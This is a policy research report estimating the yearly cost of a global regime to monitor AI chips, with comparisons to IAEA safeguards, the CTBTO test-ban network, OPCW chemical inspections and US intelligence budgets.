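# The annual cost of a permanent global compute monitoring regime

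## What would the regime have to watch, and which costs count?

A compute monitoring regime is a system governments would use to track the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), so that they could enforce limits on its development. "Compute" means processing power and the chips that supply it. Researchers have published several designs since 2023, mostly to slow or stop the building of AI systems that might escape human control or give someone a decisive weapon. No such regime exists yet. The closest practices today are national export controls on AI chips and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

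### Why compute is countable

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI calculations, which consist of many simple multiplications and additions done at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. This report counts computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre is a building that holds computers with their power supply and cooling, and the largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

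Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through vast amounts of text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. Using the finished model is called inference. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it requires. An H100 can do about 989 trillion of these a second at a common level of precision. At that rate, one chip would need about 32 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), and a run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about four months. The chips must also exchange results constantly during training, over much faster connections than inference needs, so developers usually put them in one building.

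The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons why compute is promising to monitor: advanced AI requires it, large installations are detectable, owners can deny others access to a chip but not to a file that has been copied, capacity is measurable, and few companies make or hold much of it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise argues that controls are easier to place on a physical asset than on data or algorithms. But it adds that the best graphics chips in gaming computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a regime must either govern gaming chips too or accept a gap.

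### A draft agreement and its thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty has no expiry date, but they intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses.

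Under the draft, nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used for its V3 model (3 × 10^24). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped at 10^23 FLOP. To enforce these limits, states must place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site (one the monitor knows about) and give inspectors continuing physical access to it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

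The choice of 16 follows from how long a cluster of a given size needs to break the ban. The times below are from Scher and colleagues, who assume that chips run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision format. The power column is based on the 700 watts that one H100 draws and excludes cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power drawn by the chips | Ease of finding, per Scher and colleagues |
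|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 MW | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 MW | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kW | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | Close to the point where it gets quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kW | Challenging |

The threshold quantity is the number of diverted chips that would suffice for one forbidden run within a given time. For a run of 10^24 FLOP in four months, it is about 100 chips, which would cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices and draw as much electricity as a hundred American homes. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP instead, the threshold quantity for the same four months would be about 10,000 chips, which need a substantial building and a visible power connection. The cost of enforcement therefore depends heavily on where the ban begins, perhaps more than on any choice about inspectors or satellites.

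### The tasks, from factory to enforcement

Scher and colleagues would have monitors track each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation in a declared site, and would halt production at any plant that monitors cannot cover. This looks like the regime's most manageable task, because the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies and plants. By their account, Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require. China's emerging domestic supply chain is a partial exception. The cost of tracking new chips should depend more on the number of plants, which is small, than on the number of chips they produce.

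Locating the chips already in use is harder. The draft gives each state 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites where necessary, and hand over a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. The 120-day deadline is optimistic, since the drafters themselves, in an appendix, expect to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allow two years for the rest. They also think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and those chips would be missing from ordinary sales records. Most of the cost of finding and moving the chips falls at the start, but the cost of keeping the register accurate recurs every year.

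Next, the monitors must check what the declared chips are doing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier study describes the low-technology version, in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. Scher and colleagues add measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check whether the operator described it truthfully. Any run that needs approval also needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site. As a guide to staffing, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

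Hardware might eventually replace on-site inspectors, but not soon enough to assume it, so an estimate based on present methods has to include them. Scher and colleagues think security features inside the chip that could withstand a capable state would likely take two to five years to develop. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices attached to a data centre's network, which engineers might design and build within months, although they regard the cost of using them at scale as an open question. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think hardware verification between rival states could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

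The regime would also have to look for undeclared sites. Satellites can identify a data centre of 10,000 chips by its footprint, electrical substation and waste heat. At 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as only somewhat useful and the monitoring of electricity use as no help, which leaves sales records, interviews, informants and surveillance of black markets. They don't require states to spy or give the treaty's staff an intelligence service, but they expect governments to search out of self-interest and pass on what they find. A suspicion can lead to a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but no state has to accept more than 20 of these a year. The cap keeps the cost of challenge inspections small, but it also means that most of the searching must happen before inspectors visit a site.

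The last step is the response to a violation. Under the draft, this starts with requests for clarification, which a state must answer within five days, and can escalate to sanctions and, in the extreme, to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares the parts of such a system to taxation: the tax code sets the rules, withholding and collection enforce them, and audits verify that people paid. Monitoring corresponds mainly to the audits. Its annual cost should include the staff who assess evidence and prepare a case, but not military strikes, which would be rare and whose cost would depend on the war that followed.

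Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, because such research reduces the number of chips needed for a given capability. The estimate excludes the cost of policing researchers because that is a separate task from counting chips.

### Two possible operators

Very different organisations could do the same tasks. One option is a treaty body funded by its members. In the draft, this is a technical body under an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Council members pay for the regular budget, and each has a veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, backed by an agreement to keep advanced chips from spreading. Existing organisations give little guidance on what a new one would cost. A Lawfare article reviewed the budgets of 20 of them and found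 a vast range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has $10 million a year.

The other operator is a single dominant power that keeps the most capable AI for itself and prevents everyone else from building it. Scher and colleagues reject a related strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents. American export controls on chips are a limited precedent, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats them as a place to test methods that broader agreements could use.

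It is unclear whether a dominant power or a treaty body would run the regime more cheaply. A dominant power would not need to convince a rival that its findings are honest. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China each run a full verification effort alongside the treaty body, so up to three teams may examine the same evidence. But other states would have little reason to declare their chips to a dominant power or admit its inspectors, so it would save on shared institutions and spend more on searching. Past treaties suggest a similar division. Uppsala University (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals at declared facilities, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. National technical means, which are states' own satellites and signals interception, appear mostly in treaties between two countries.

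The choice between them also involves more than money. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power. Under a monopoly, this centralisation would be the system's purpose.

### Four kinds of cost

The monitoring body's budget is the most visible cost. It covers salaries, travel, cameras, seals and the computers that process the data. If a dominant power does the monitoring instead, the equivalent is the budget of whichever agency is responsible.

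National intelligence adds to the cost. States already fly satellites and intercept communications for other reasons, so only the marginal cost of searching for AI chips counts.

Compliance costs fall on chip makers, data centre operators and, if the regime tracks payments, banks. They include record-keeping, secure rooms, escorts for inspectors, and moving small clusters into monitored buildings. These costs would not appear in a treaty body's accounts, which makes them easy to overlook.

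The value of AI use forgone is what the world loses because nobody may build the forbidden systems. This loss may well exceed all the other costs combined, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. The estimate covers the monitoring body, intelligence and compliance, but excludes forgone use because that loss depends on what the rules forbid, while the other costs depend on how anyone checks them. The value of forgone use also depends on how dangerous the forbidden systems would have been, and someone who expects them to cause a catastrophe will count their absence as a gain.

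Some costs are hard to classify. Harack and colleagues list slower AI computations among the things states might accept in exchange for greater certainty. Where checking slows permitted work, the loss is a compliance cost. A harder case is the draft's rule that operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. A regime with too few inspectors could then look cheap only because much of the world's AI hardware stood idle. To avoid this, the estimate assumes enough monitoring for permitted work to continue.

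### Three scopes

How much of this a regime attempts will affect its price at least as much as who runs it. Three scopes cover the range.

Scope A covers only large declared data centres, meaning those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, the threshold Scher and colleagues use in their appendix. Monitors register the chips at these sites and check their use. Because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, this scope covers most of the world's AI compute with comparatively few inspectors.

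Scope B extends monitoring to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and includes tracking new chips from the factory and registering existing ones. The case for it is strongest if developers learn to train one model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, because small data centres would then matter as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this, as a deliberately pessimistic premise.

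Scope C is scope B plus a worldwide search for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues divide verification in much the same way, between showing that declared uses follow the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist, but they consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. The main argument for searching comes from Scher and colleagues, who argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a regime that monitors 99 per cent of chips may still fail. The cost of scope C has no natural upper limit. It rises as the searchers look for smaller sites and as they demand a higher detection probability, meaning the chance of finding a violation of a given size within a given time. Any cost estimate for scope C therefore has to specify the smallest site the search is meant to find and the detection probability.

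## What do nuclear safeguards and the test-ban network cost?

Evidence on the cost of monitoring compute has to come from bodies that do comparable work on weapons, of which three are relevant. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants and the material in them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, most of them private. Together they cost about €370 million a year, counting only the verification part of the IAEA's budget. That would have bought roughly 14,000 H100 chips in 2025.

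### The IAEA's budget and workload

Under IAEA safeguards, each state records its nuclear material and reports the totals. Inspectors then visit to count and measure the material, and they leave cameras and seals so that nobody can move it unnoticed between visits.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, out of an operational regular budget of €436.1 million. Member states fund the regular budget through compulsory contributions, and some also contribute voluntarily. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that the agency spent €161.8 million on verification from the regular budget that year and another €28.4 million from voluntary contributions. The voluntary portion was 9 per cent higher than in 2022, mainly because of the extra work of carrying out safeguards in Ukraine during the war.

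The most complete staffing and workload figures are also from 2023. The IAEA then had 848 safeguards staff, and elsewhere it describes a core group of over 275 inspectors. That year the agency carried out 3,136 field verifications, spent 14,302 days in the field, collected 1,165 samples, and maintained 1,376 cameras. Its safeguards covered 1,367 sites, from large reactors to places with little nuclear material, such as university laboratories. Totals for 2024 were similar, with more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites in 190 states.

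Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reported that the number of sites passed 1,400 in 2025, while the number of verifications fell slightly to just under 3,000. But the agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images that year, up from 1,768 in 2023, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The 2026 verification budget works out to about €130,000 for each of the 1,300 sites in 2024, or about €12,000 for each field day in 2023. Both figures mix years and leave out voluntary contributions and the agency's overheads. The table compares them with two alternatives.

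| What the total includes | Total | Per site | Per field day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 verification budget only | €171 million | €130,000 | €12,000 |
| 2023 spending, with voluntary money (no mixing of years) | €190 million | €139,000 | €13,300 |
| 2026 budget, a share of overheads, and voluntary money at its 2023 level | €247 million | €190,000 | €17,300 |

Mixing figures from different years makes little difference to the result, but overheads make a larger one. The 2026 budget contains €94.6 million for policy, management and administration, and verification makes up half of the rest of the agency's regular budget. The last row therefore adds half of the overheads, about €47 million. A new treaty body would need its own lawyers, accountants and personnel office, so €190,000 a site is probably the fairer figure for it. An existing agency that took on compute monitoring as an extra task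 might come closer to €130,000.

None of the rows includes what states and companies spend. Governments must run national accounting systems for nuclear material, plant operators must keep the records and escort the inspectors, and the European Atomic Energy Community has its own inspectors. Twenty-three states and the European Commission also give the IAEA research, equipment and places to train. The agency's costs rise when national authorities do their part badly. It reports that some states still have no accounting system, that some authorities lack legal powers or independence from the plants they oversee, and that fixing such problems took additional money and effort. A compute regime would also depend on national regulators and data centre operators, and its costs would probably rise if they did their part badly.

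The IAEA spends most of its money on equipment, laboratories, and analysts in Vienna who compare each state's reports with satellite images, trade data and inspection results, rather than on inspectors' time in nuclear plants. Only about one safeguards employee in three is an inspector. If the total number of field days counts each inspector's days separately, 275 inspectors average about 52 field days a year. A field day includes travel and rest, so it is a looser unit than the agency's usual measure, the person-day, which is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours on one day.

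### How the cost rises with intrusiveness

The average of €130,000 a site covers states that are treated very differently. States with almost no nuclear material are among the cheapest. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. The IAEA could not send inspectors to check on the 21 of these states that had the original version of the protocol.

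States with substantial nuclear industries can also qualify for lighter checks. If a state has given the IAEA broad access and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, inspectors visit declared plants less often and do less there. The IAEA applied this arrangement in 70 states in 2023. It had to economise because the amount of material and the number of sites had grown faster than its budget.

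The IAEA does very little inspection, for their size, in the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In 2023 it applied safeguards at only ten facilities across China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, chosen from lists the five governments offered. One reason it gives for choosing a facility is to gain experience with new equipment.

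The IAEA's budget has a serious weakness as a guide to the cost of monitoring compute. Most AI chips are in the United States and China, so a compute regime would have to do most of its inspecting there, but those are the places where the IAEA inspects least. Its budget therefore offers almost no evidence of what it costs to inspect a superpower's most valuable industry when that country wants to keep its secrets.

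The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how much it can cost to inspect one country closely. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and let inspectors monitor activities that ordinary safeguards do not cover, including the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In August 2025 the IAEA put the cost of these extra measures, together with Iran's additional protocol (an agreement that widens inspectors' access), at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million. The €10.4 million is in addition to the cost of routine safeguards in Iran. It equals 6 per cent of the agency's verification budget, or the average cost of safeguarding about 80 ordinary sites.

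By then, though, Iran had long since stopped cooperating with the extra measures. It abandoned its commitments under the deal in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed to monitor them. As a result, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made. By September 2026 even routine inspection had nearly ceased. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had done no verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant.

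The episode is relevant to the plan to track AI chips from the factory, because a register of chips depends on an unbroken record of production. If a government shut monitors out of a chip plant for a year, they would no longer know how many chips existed, and letting them back in would not restore the register. They would have to reconstruct that year's output from the plant's own records and its purchases of materials, and would probably never be sure of the result. A budget based on normal operation leaves out the cost of this work.

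The most demanding inspections are at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, where construction began in 1993 and commercial operation has yet to start, would dissolve up to 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year and separate about eight tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. Rokkasho would produce about 1,000 significant quantities a year, and an error of 1 per cent in measuring the flow could conceal ten of them. Because an annual stocktaking cannot resolve that much uncertainty, the IAEA uses continuous inspection, with inspectors present while the plant runs, instruments on the tanks, and a laboratory on the site.

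Keeping one inspector on duty day and night would cost about €1.1 million a year, eight times the cost of an average site. Three eight-hour shifts a day add up to 1,095 person-days a year, which requires five inspectors working about 220 days each. The IAEA's total safeguards spending in 2023, including equipment and travel, came to about €224,000 per staff member. Multiplying the 1,095 days by €12,000 per field day would give €13 million, roughly twelve times as much. That overstates the cost because the €12,000 figure spreads the entire safeguards budget over relatively few days in the field, and most of that budget would not grow with each extra shift.

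If a compute regime keeps resident inspectors at a data centre, their cost should therefore be calculated from the number of posts. The field-day figure is better suited to occasional visits.

### The test-ban network

The CTBTO's network is the closest thing to a permanent global search. The treaty behind it, open for signature since 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. A preparatory commission runs the network in the meantime. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for radioactive gases.

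The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives a budget of $139.31 million for 2025 and a staff of 340. The CTBTO's *The Organization* gives the same budget for 2026. By mid-2025 the CTBTO had installed 301 of its 321 planned stations, so the 2025 budget comes to about $463,000 per installed station.

This figure is too high because it includes spending on work other than verification. About 80 per cent of the organisation's money since 1997 has gone to verification programmes, and at that share the yearly cost falls to $370,000 a station. The figure is also too low because it counts 117 auxiliary seismic stations, which their host countries are responsible for running and maintaining. The commission's regular budget pays only for authenticating those stations' data and sending it to Vienna. Spreading the whole budget over the other 184 stations gives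 $757,000 each. A station that the organisation fully supports probably costs between $370,000 and $757,000 a year, excluding host states' spending.

The history of the budget is more useful for a permanent regime. From 1997 to 2025 the commission had $3.15 billion in total. Less than a fifth of that, $558 million, was capital for installing and upgrading stations, or about $1.9 million for each installed station. The rest went on staff, maintenance, data processing and administration.

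Capital spending also continues after the stations are built. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, and the organisation delivered 350 shipments to 63 countries. It has delayed replacing major equipment by making it last longer, but warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. The present budget may therefore be less than the network needs in the long run. Some data already fail to arrive. In 2024 the share received ranged from 84 to 98 per cent, depending on the type of station.

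These costs exclude a large item, on-site inspections of suspected explosions. The treaty allows them only after it enters into force, so the organisation has trained and bought equipment for inspections but has never carried out a real one. Its $139 million pays for detecting suspicious events and preparing to investigate them. A compute regime would also have to carry out investigations, probably often, because its leads would be weaker.

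### Chemical inspectors in private industry

The OPCW resembles a compute inspectorate in a different way, because it sends inspectors into private factories that mostly make ordinary products. It has about 500 staff and an annual budget of roughly €80 million. It can inspect about 5,000 industrial plants, and it carried out 241 such inspections in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted travel. Dividing the whole budget by 241 gives about €330,000 per inspection. This is an upper bound, because the budget also covered checks on the destruction of chemical weapons and help for states that might face a chemical attack.

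The OPCW keeps its costs down by inspecting only a sample of plants each year. It carries out 241 inspections a year, so inspectors visit the average plant about once in 20 years, although they visit plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals far more often. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the burden on business. For plants that handle the less dangerous chemicals, inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice and finish within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

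Data centre operators would want similar protection, because the machines that inspectors need to examine also hold customers' data and the weights of valuable AI models. But a chemical-style timetable would not work for large clusters. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. With five days' notice, an operator could finish a forbidden run, copy the model elsewhere, delete the logs and return to permitted work before the inspectors arrived.

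Sampling might still help with the small clusters in scope B. A hundred chips need about four months for the same run, so a surprise visit has a reasonable chance of catching it in progress. If inspectors could visit a random sample of small sites unannounced each year, the regime could cover many thousands of them without paying to visit each one. How well this deters cheating depends on the penalty and on whether the operator can hide the work quickly, and we can't determine either from the OPCW's experience.

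### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In some ways chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of plutonium in solution always have some error. They are also not radioactive, so inspectors can handle them without shielding.

Nuclear safeguards also suggest that the scale of the accounting is manageable. In 2023 the IAEA had about 236,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, at a cost of around €800 each. The closest equivalent for compute is the threshold quantity of about 100 H100-equivalents, so 236,000 of them would be about 24 million H100-equivalents. Unlike the significant quantity of plutonium, which is fixed by physics, the threshold quantity can shrink from year to year as algorithms improve.

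Nuclear safeguards are a weaker comparison for compute monitoring because they can rely on periodic checks. The IAEA sets the frequency of its checks by how long a state would need to turn a given material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. AI chips need no conversion, since the same machines can switch between permitted and forbidden work within a day. Checking a register every few months can confirm that the chips are still there, but not what they did between checks. The regime therefore also needs either resident inspectors or instruments that record continuously. The IAEA already uses such instruments at some plants (it received data remotely from 165 facilities in 2023), and they could lower the cost of staffing.

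The physical signals differ even more. A nuclear explosion sends vibrations through the Earth and may release radioactive gases that no earthquake or quarry blast produces. Reactors and medical isotope plants release some of the same gases, so identifying an explosion still takes effort, but its signal is distinctive. An AI data centre gives off heat and noise, draws a lot of electricity and exchanges data over cables, but ordinary cloud data centres do all of this too, and bitcoin mines do most of it. A cold store or a small factory can use as much power as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

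One possible exception is the pattern of electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the building's demand for electricity can rise and fall regularly. But an observer would need a meter close to the site to see this, and the operator could smooth it out with batteries. An observer at a distance probably can't tell forbidden training from permitted inference.

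North Korea shows the limits of remote observation, even in the nuclear case. The IAEA has had no access there since April 2009. In late 2023 it observed a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon, and in December there were signs that the water was warm, which was consistent with a reactor starting up. At the nearby enrichment plant, it reported a new annex and signs that the centrifuges were running. Yet the IAEA states that without access it cannot confirm whether these facilities are operating or what they are for. These were known sites in a country with few comparable installations. A monitor looking for AI chips would face similar uncertainty at many buildings in industrial countries.

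Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can find uranium particles in these samples even if the material was removed years earlier. The IAEA took 600 such environmental samples in 2023. The agency questioned Iran for years after man-made uranium particles were found at a location Iran had never declared. Chips leave no comparable residue. Once they have been removed, an inspector finds a room with a large power connection and good cooling, and the trained model fits on a handful of disks. A compute regime therefore has to catch a violation while the chips are running, or at least still in the building, and a late tip is much less useful than it would be to a nuclear inspector.

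The IAEA's figures are thus a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of registering chips at declared sites, but a weaker one for the cost of checking what those chips do. The CTBTO's budget is no guide to the cost of the worldwide search in scope C. Its 321 stations can cover the planet because an explosion produces signals that cross borders, and monitoring costs nearly the same whether one country is under suspicion or fifty. A hidden cluster of 100 chips produces no such signal, so searchers would have to examine candidate buildings one by one, and their costs would rise with the number of ordinary buildings that look the same from outside.

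## What do national technical means cost, and how much belongs on the bill?

International inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared. States rely on their own intelligence services to find undeclared ones, and inspectorates' budgets don't include the cost of those services. The United States alone appropriated $109 billion for intelligence in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly 500 times what the IAEA spends on verification. Charging even 1 per cent of that to compute monitoring would add $1.1 billion a year, more than twice the combined cost of the three weapons bodies. The choice of accounting rule therefore matters more here than anywhere else in the estimate.

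### What intelligence adds to inspection

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) explains that imaging satellites differ in what they can see. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal sensors also need a clear sky but work at night, which would help with monitoring data centres because they give off heat around the clock. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but it records a building's shape and not its temperature.

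Signals interception could pick up a broker arranging a shipment of smuggled chips. Human sources are not strictly national technical means, but governments pay for them from the same budgets. A technician who informs on the site may be the only lead to a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows how this works in the nuclear case. While IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting Iran's declared plant at Natanz, Iran was building Fordow inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence found it. Iran told the IAEA about the site on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered, and the three governments announced the discovery four days later. Inspectors first entered the plant that October.

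The inspectors were still necessary, because only people inside the mountain could measure the halls and check the design. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, similarly concluded from American treaties with the Soviet Union that satellites and inspections complement each other but are poor substitutes for each other. Fordow was also easier to spot than most hidden data centres would be, because few legitimate projects involve tunnelling into a guarded mountain.

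### What the agencies spend

Congress funds intelligence through two programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the National Intelligence Program (NIP) funds all of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the strategic work of bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts signals. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) funds activities that meet specifically military needs. The figures below come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The totals are sums of those figures.

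| Fiscal year | NIP, $ billion | MIP, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 |
| 2027 (requested) | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

Even these totals are incomplete. For example, the military programme omits some drones whose main purpose is not collecting intelligence, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces $30.9bn US military intelligence budget*.

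The government publishes no breakdown by agency, so the available figures are old estimates or leaks. In the mid-1990s Krass put the budget of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites, at about $7 billion a year and the NSA's at about $3.5 billion. The best later figures come from the 2013 budget request, which Edward Snowden leaked and the Washington Post published. The request totalled $52.6 billion for the national programme, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA, $10.3 billion for the NRO, and $4.9 billion for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images. The last three agencies, which do most of the technical collection, accounted for 49 per cent of the total.

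Commercial images are much cheaper. In 2022 the NRO signed ten-year contracts with three American satellite companies. Two of them, Maxar and BlackSky, announced maximum values of $3.24 billion and about $1.02 billion, or about $430 million a year combined if the government uses every option. The images serve many purposes across the government, so a search for data centres would need only a fraction of that money.

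China publishes no intelligence budget, and its official defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan ($246 billion) in 2025, does not list intelligence spending separately. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military, China had more than 359 intelligence and reconnaissance satellites in January of that year, over three times as many as in 2018. China, like the United States, could therefore begin searching for foreign data centres with satellites it already has.

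### How Congress's accountants handled the problem in 1990

The Congressional Budget Office faced a similar allocation problem at the end of the Cold War, when a senator asked it to estimate the cost of five pending arms control accords. The largest covered long-range nuclear weapons, and the others covered conventional forces in Europe, nuclear tests and chemical weapons. The office estimated that inspections and compliance would cost the United States $645 million to $3.03 billion in one-time costs, mostly in the first two or three years, and $190 million to $660 million a year after that. Consumer prices have risen about two and a half times since 1990, so the annual range is roughly $0.5 billion to $1.7 billion in today's money.

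Those totals exclude satellites. The office thought that agencies already gathered most of the necessary information for other purposes, and that the treaties might reduce the need for satellites by closing bases and supplying data. It acknowledged that a demand for more frequent coverage could require new satellites. Its unofficial estimate for a large optical satellite was $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion, including launch, and one Senate proposal would have meant buying one to three satellites a year indefinitely.

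The Congressional Budget Office in effect used two accounting rules. For inspectors, escorts and transport aircraft, it counted what a private contractor might charge for the whole job, even where the military already had the people and planes. For satellites, it counted only the cost of possible additions and judged that few were likely. Krass later assumed that arms control accounted for at most 10 per cent of the main technical agencies' budgets, or about $1 billion a year. If the office had included a similar sum, its highest annual figure would have been two and a half times as large, and satellites and interception would have cost more than all the inspections.

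Some inspection costs were lower than the office expected. For an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it had estimated that permanent monitoring at the gates of two missile plants, one in each country, would cost the United States $30 million to $50 million a year. Congress's auditors later put the average at $12.4 million. Part of the apparent saving may come from bookkeeping. Krass points out that the inspection agency treated its military staff as free and that the figures left out FBI counterintelligence work.

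### Three ways to divide the same budget

Krass writes that arms controllers treated intelligence as a "free good" during the Cold War. The satellites were already watching for a Soviet attack, so using them to check a treaty seemed to cost nothing. But a satellite that photographs a suspected data centre may miss a missile base, and somebody has to study the picture. These costs belong on the treaty's bill, but the full cost of the satellite does not, because the satellite also does other work.

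There are three plausible rules for how much of the cost of national technical means to assign to the monitoring regime. The marginal-cost rule counts only the extra spending that monitoring causes. The share-of-tasking rule assigns part of the agencies' existing budget, in proportion to how much of their collection and analysis monitoring takes up. The stand-alone rule counts what a government would pay to build the necessary capability if it had no other use for it.

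The table compares the rules on the same budget. If the three technical agencies still receive 49 per cent of the national programme, as in the 2013 request, they get about $39 billion of the $78.1 billion for 2026. The table's assumptions are illustrative, except for the 10 per cent share, which is Krass's upper figure for arms control as a whole.

| Rule | Assumption | Annual charge |
|---|---|---|
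| Marginal cost | 500 more staff at $300,000 each, $100 million of commercial images, $50 million for sources and equipment | $0.3 billion |
| Share of tasking | 10 per cent of the agencies' work | $3.9 billion |
| Stand-alone cost | Half of the present system would be needed even with no other task | $19 billion |

The highest charge is more than 60 times the lowest, although the satellites and the budget are the same in each row.

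The $19 billion in the last row can be roughly checked against an appendix in which the Congressional Budget Office estimated what it would take to watch every point on Earth continuously. Because each satellite at 500 kilometres sees only a limited area and the Earth turns beneath it, the office calculated that the job would take 32 radar satellites, in four strings of eight. At 1,000 kilometres, about 15 might be enough. If each satellite lasted four years, the government would have to launch four to eight a year, at a total annual cost of $5 billion to $15 billion, including ground stations and analysts. That is $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion in today's money, a range that includes the $19 billion.

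It is not a strong check. The office was thinking partly of mobile missiles, which can move between satellite passes. A data centre does not move, so an image every few weeks would usually be enough, and sensors have improved greatly since 1990. But the office priced only images, and a search for small clusters would depend more on intercepted messages and informants.

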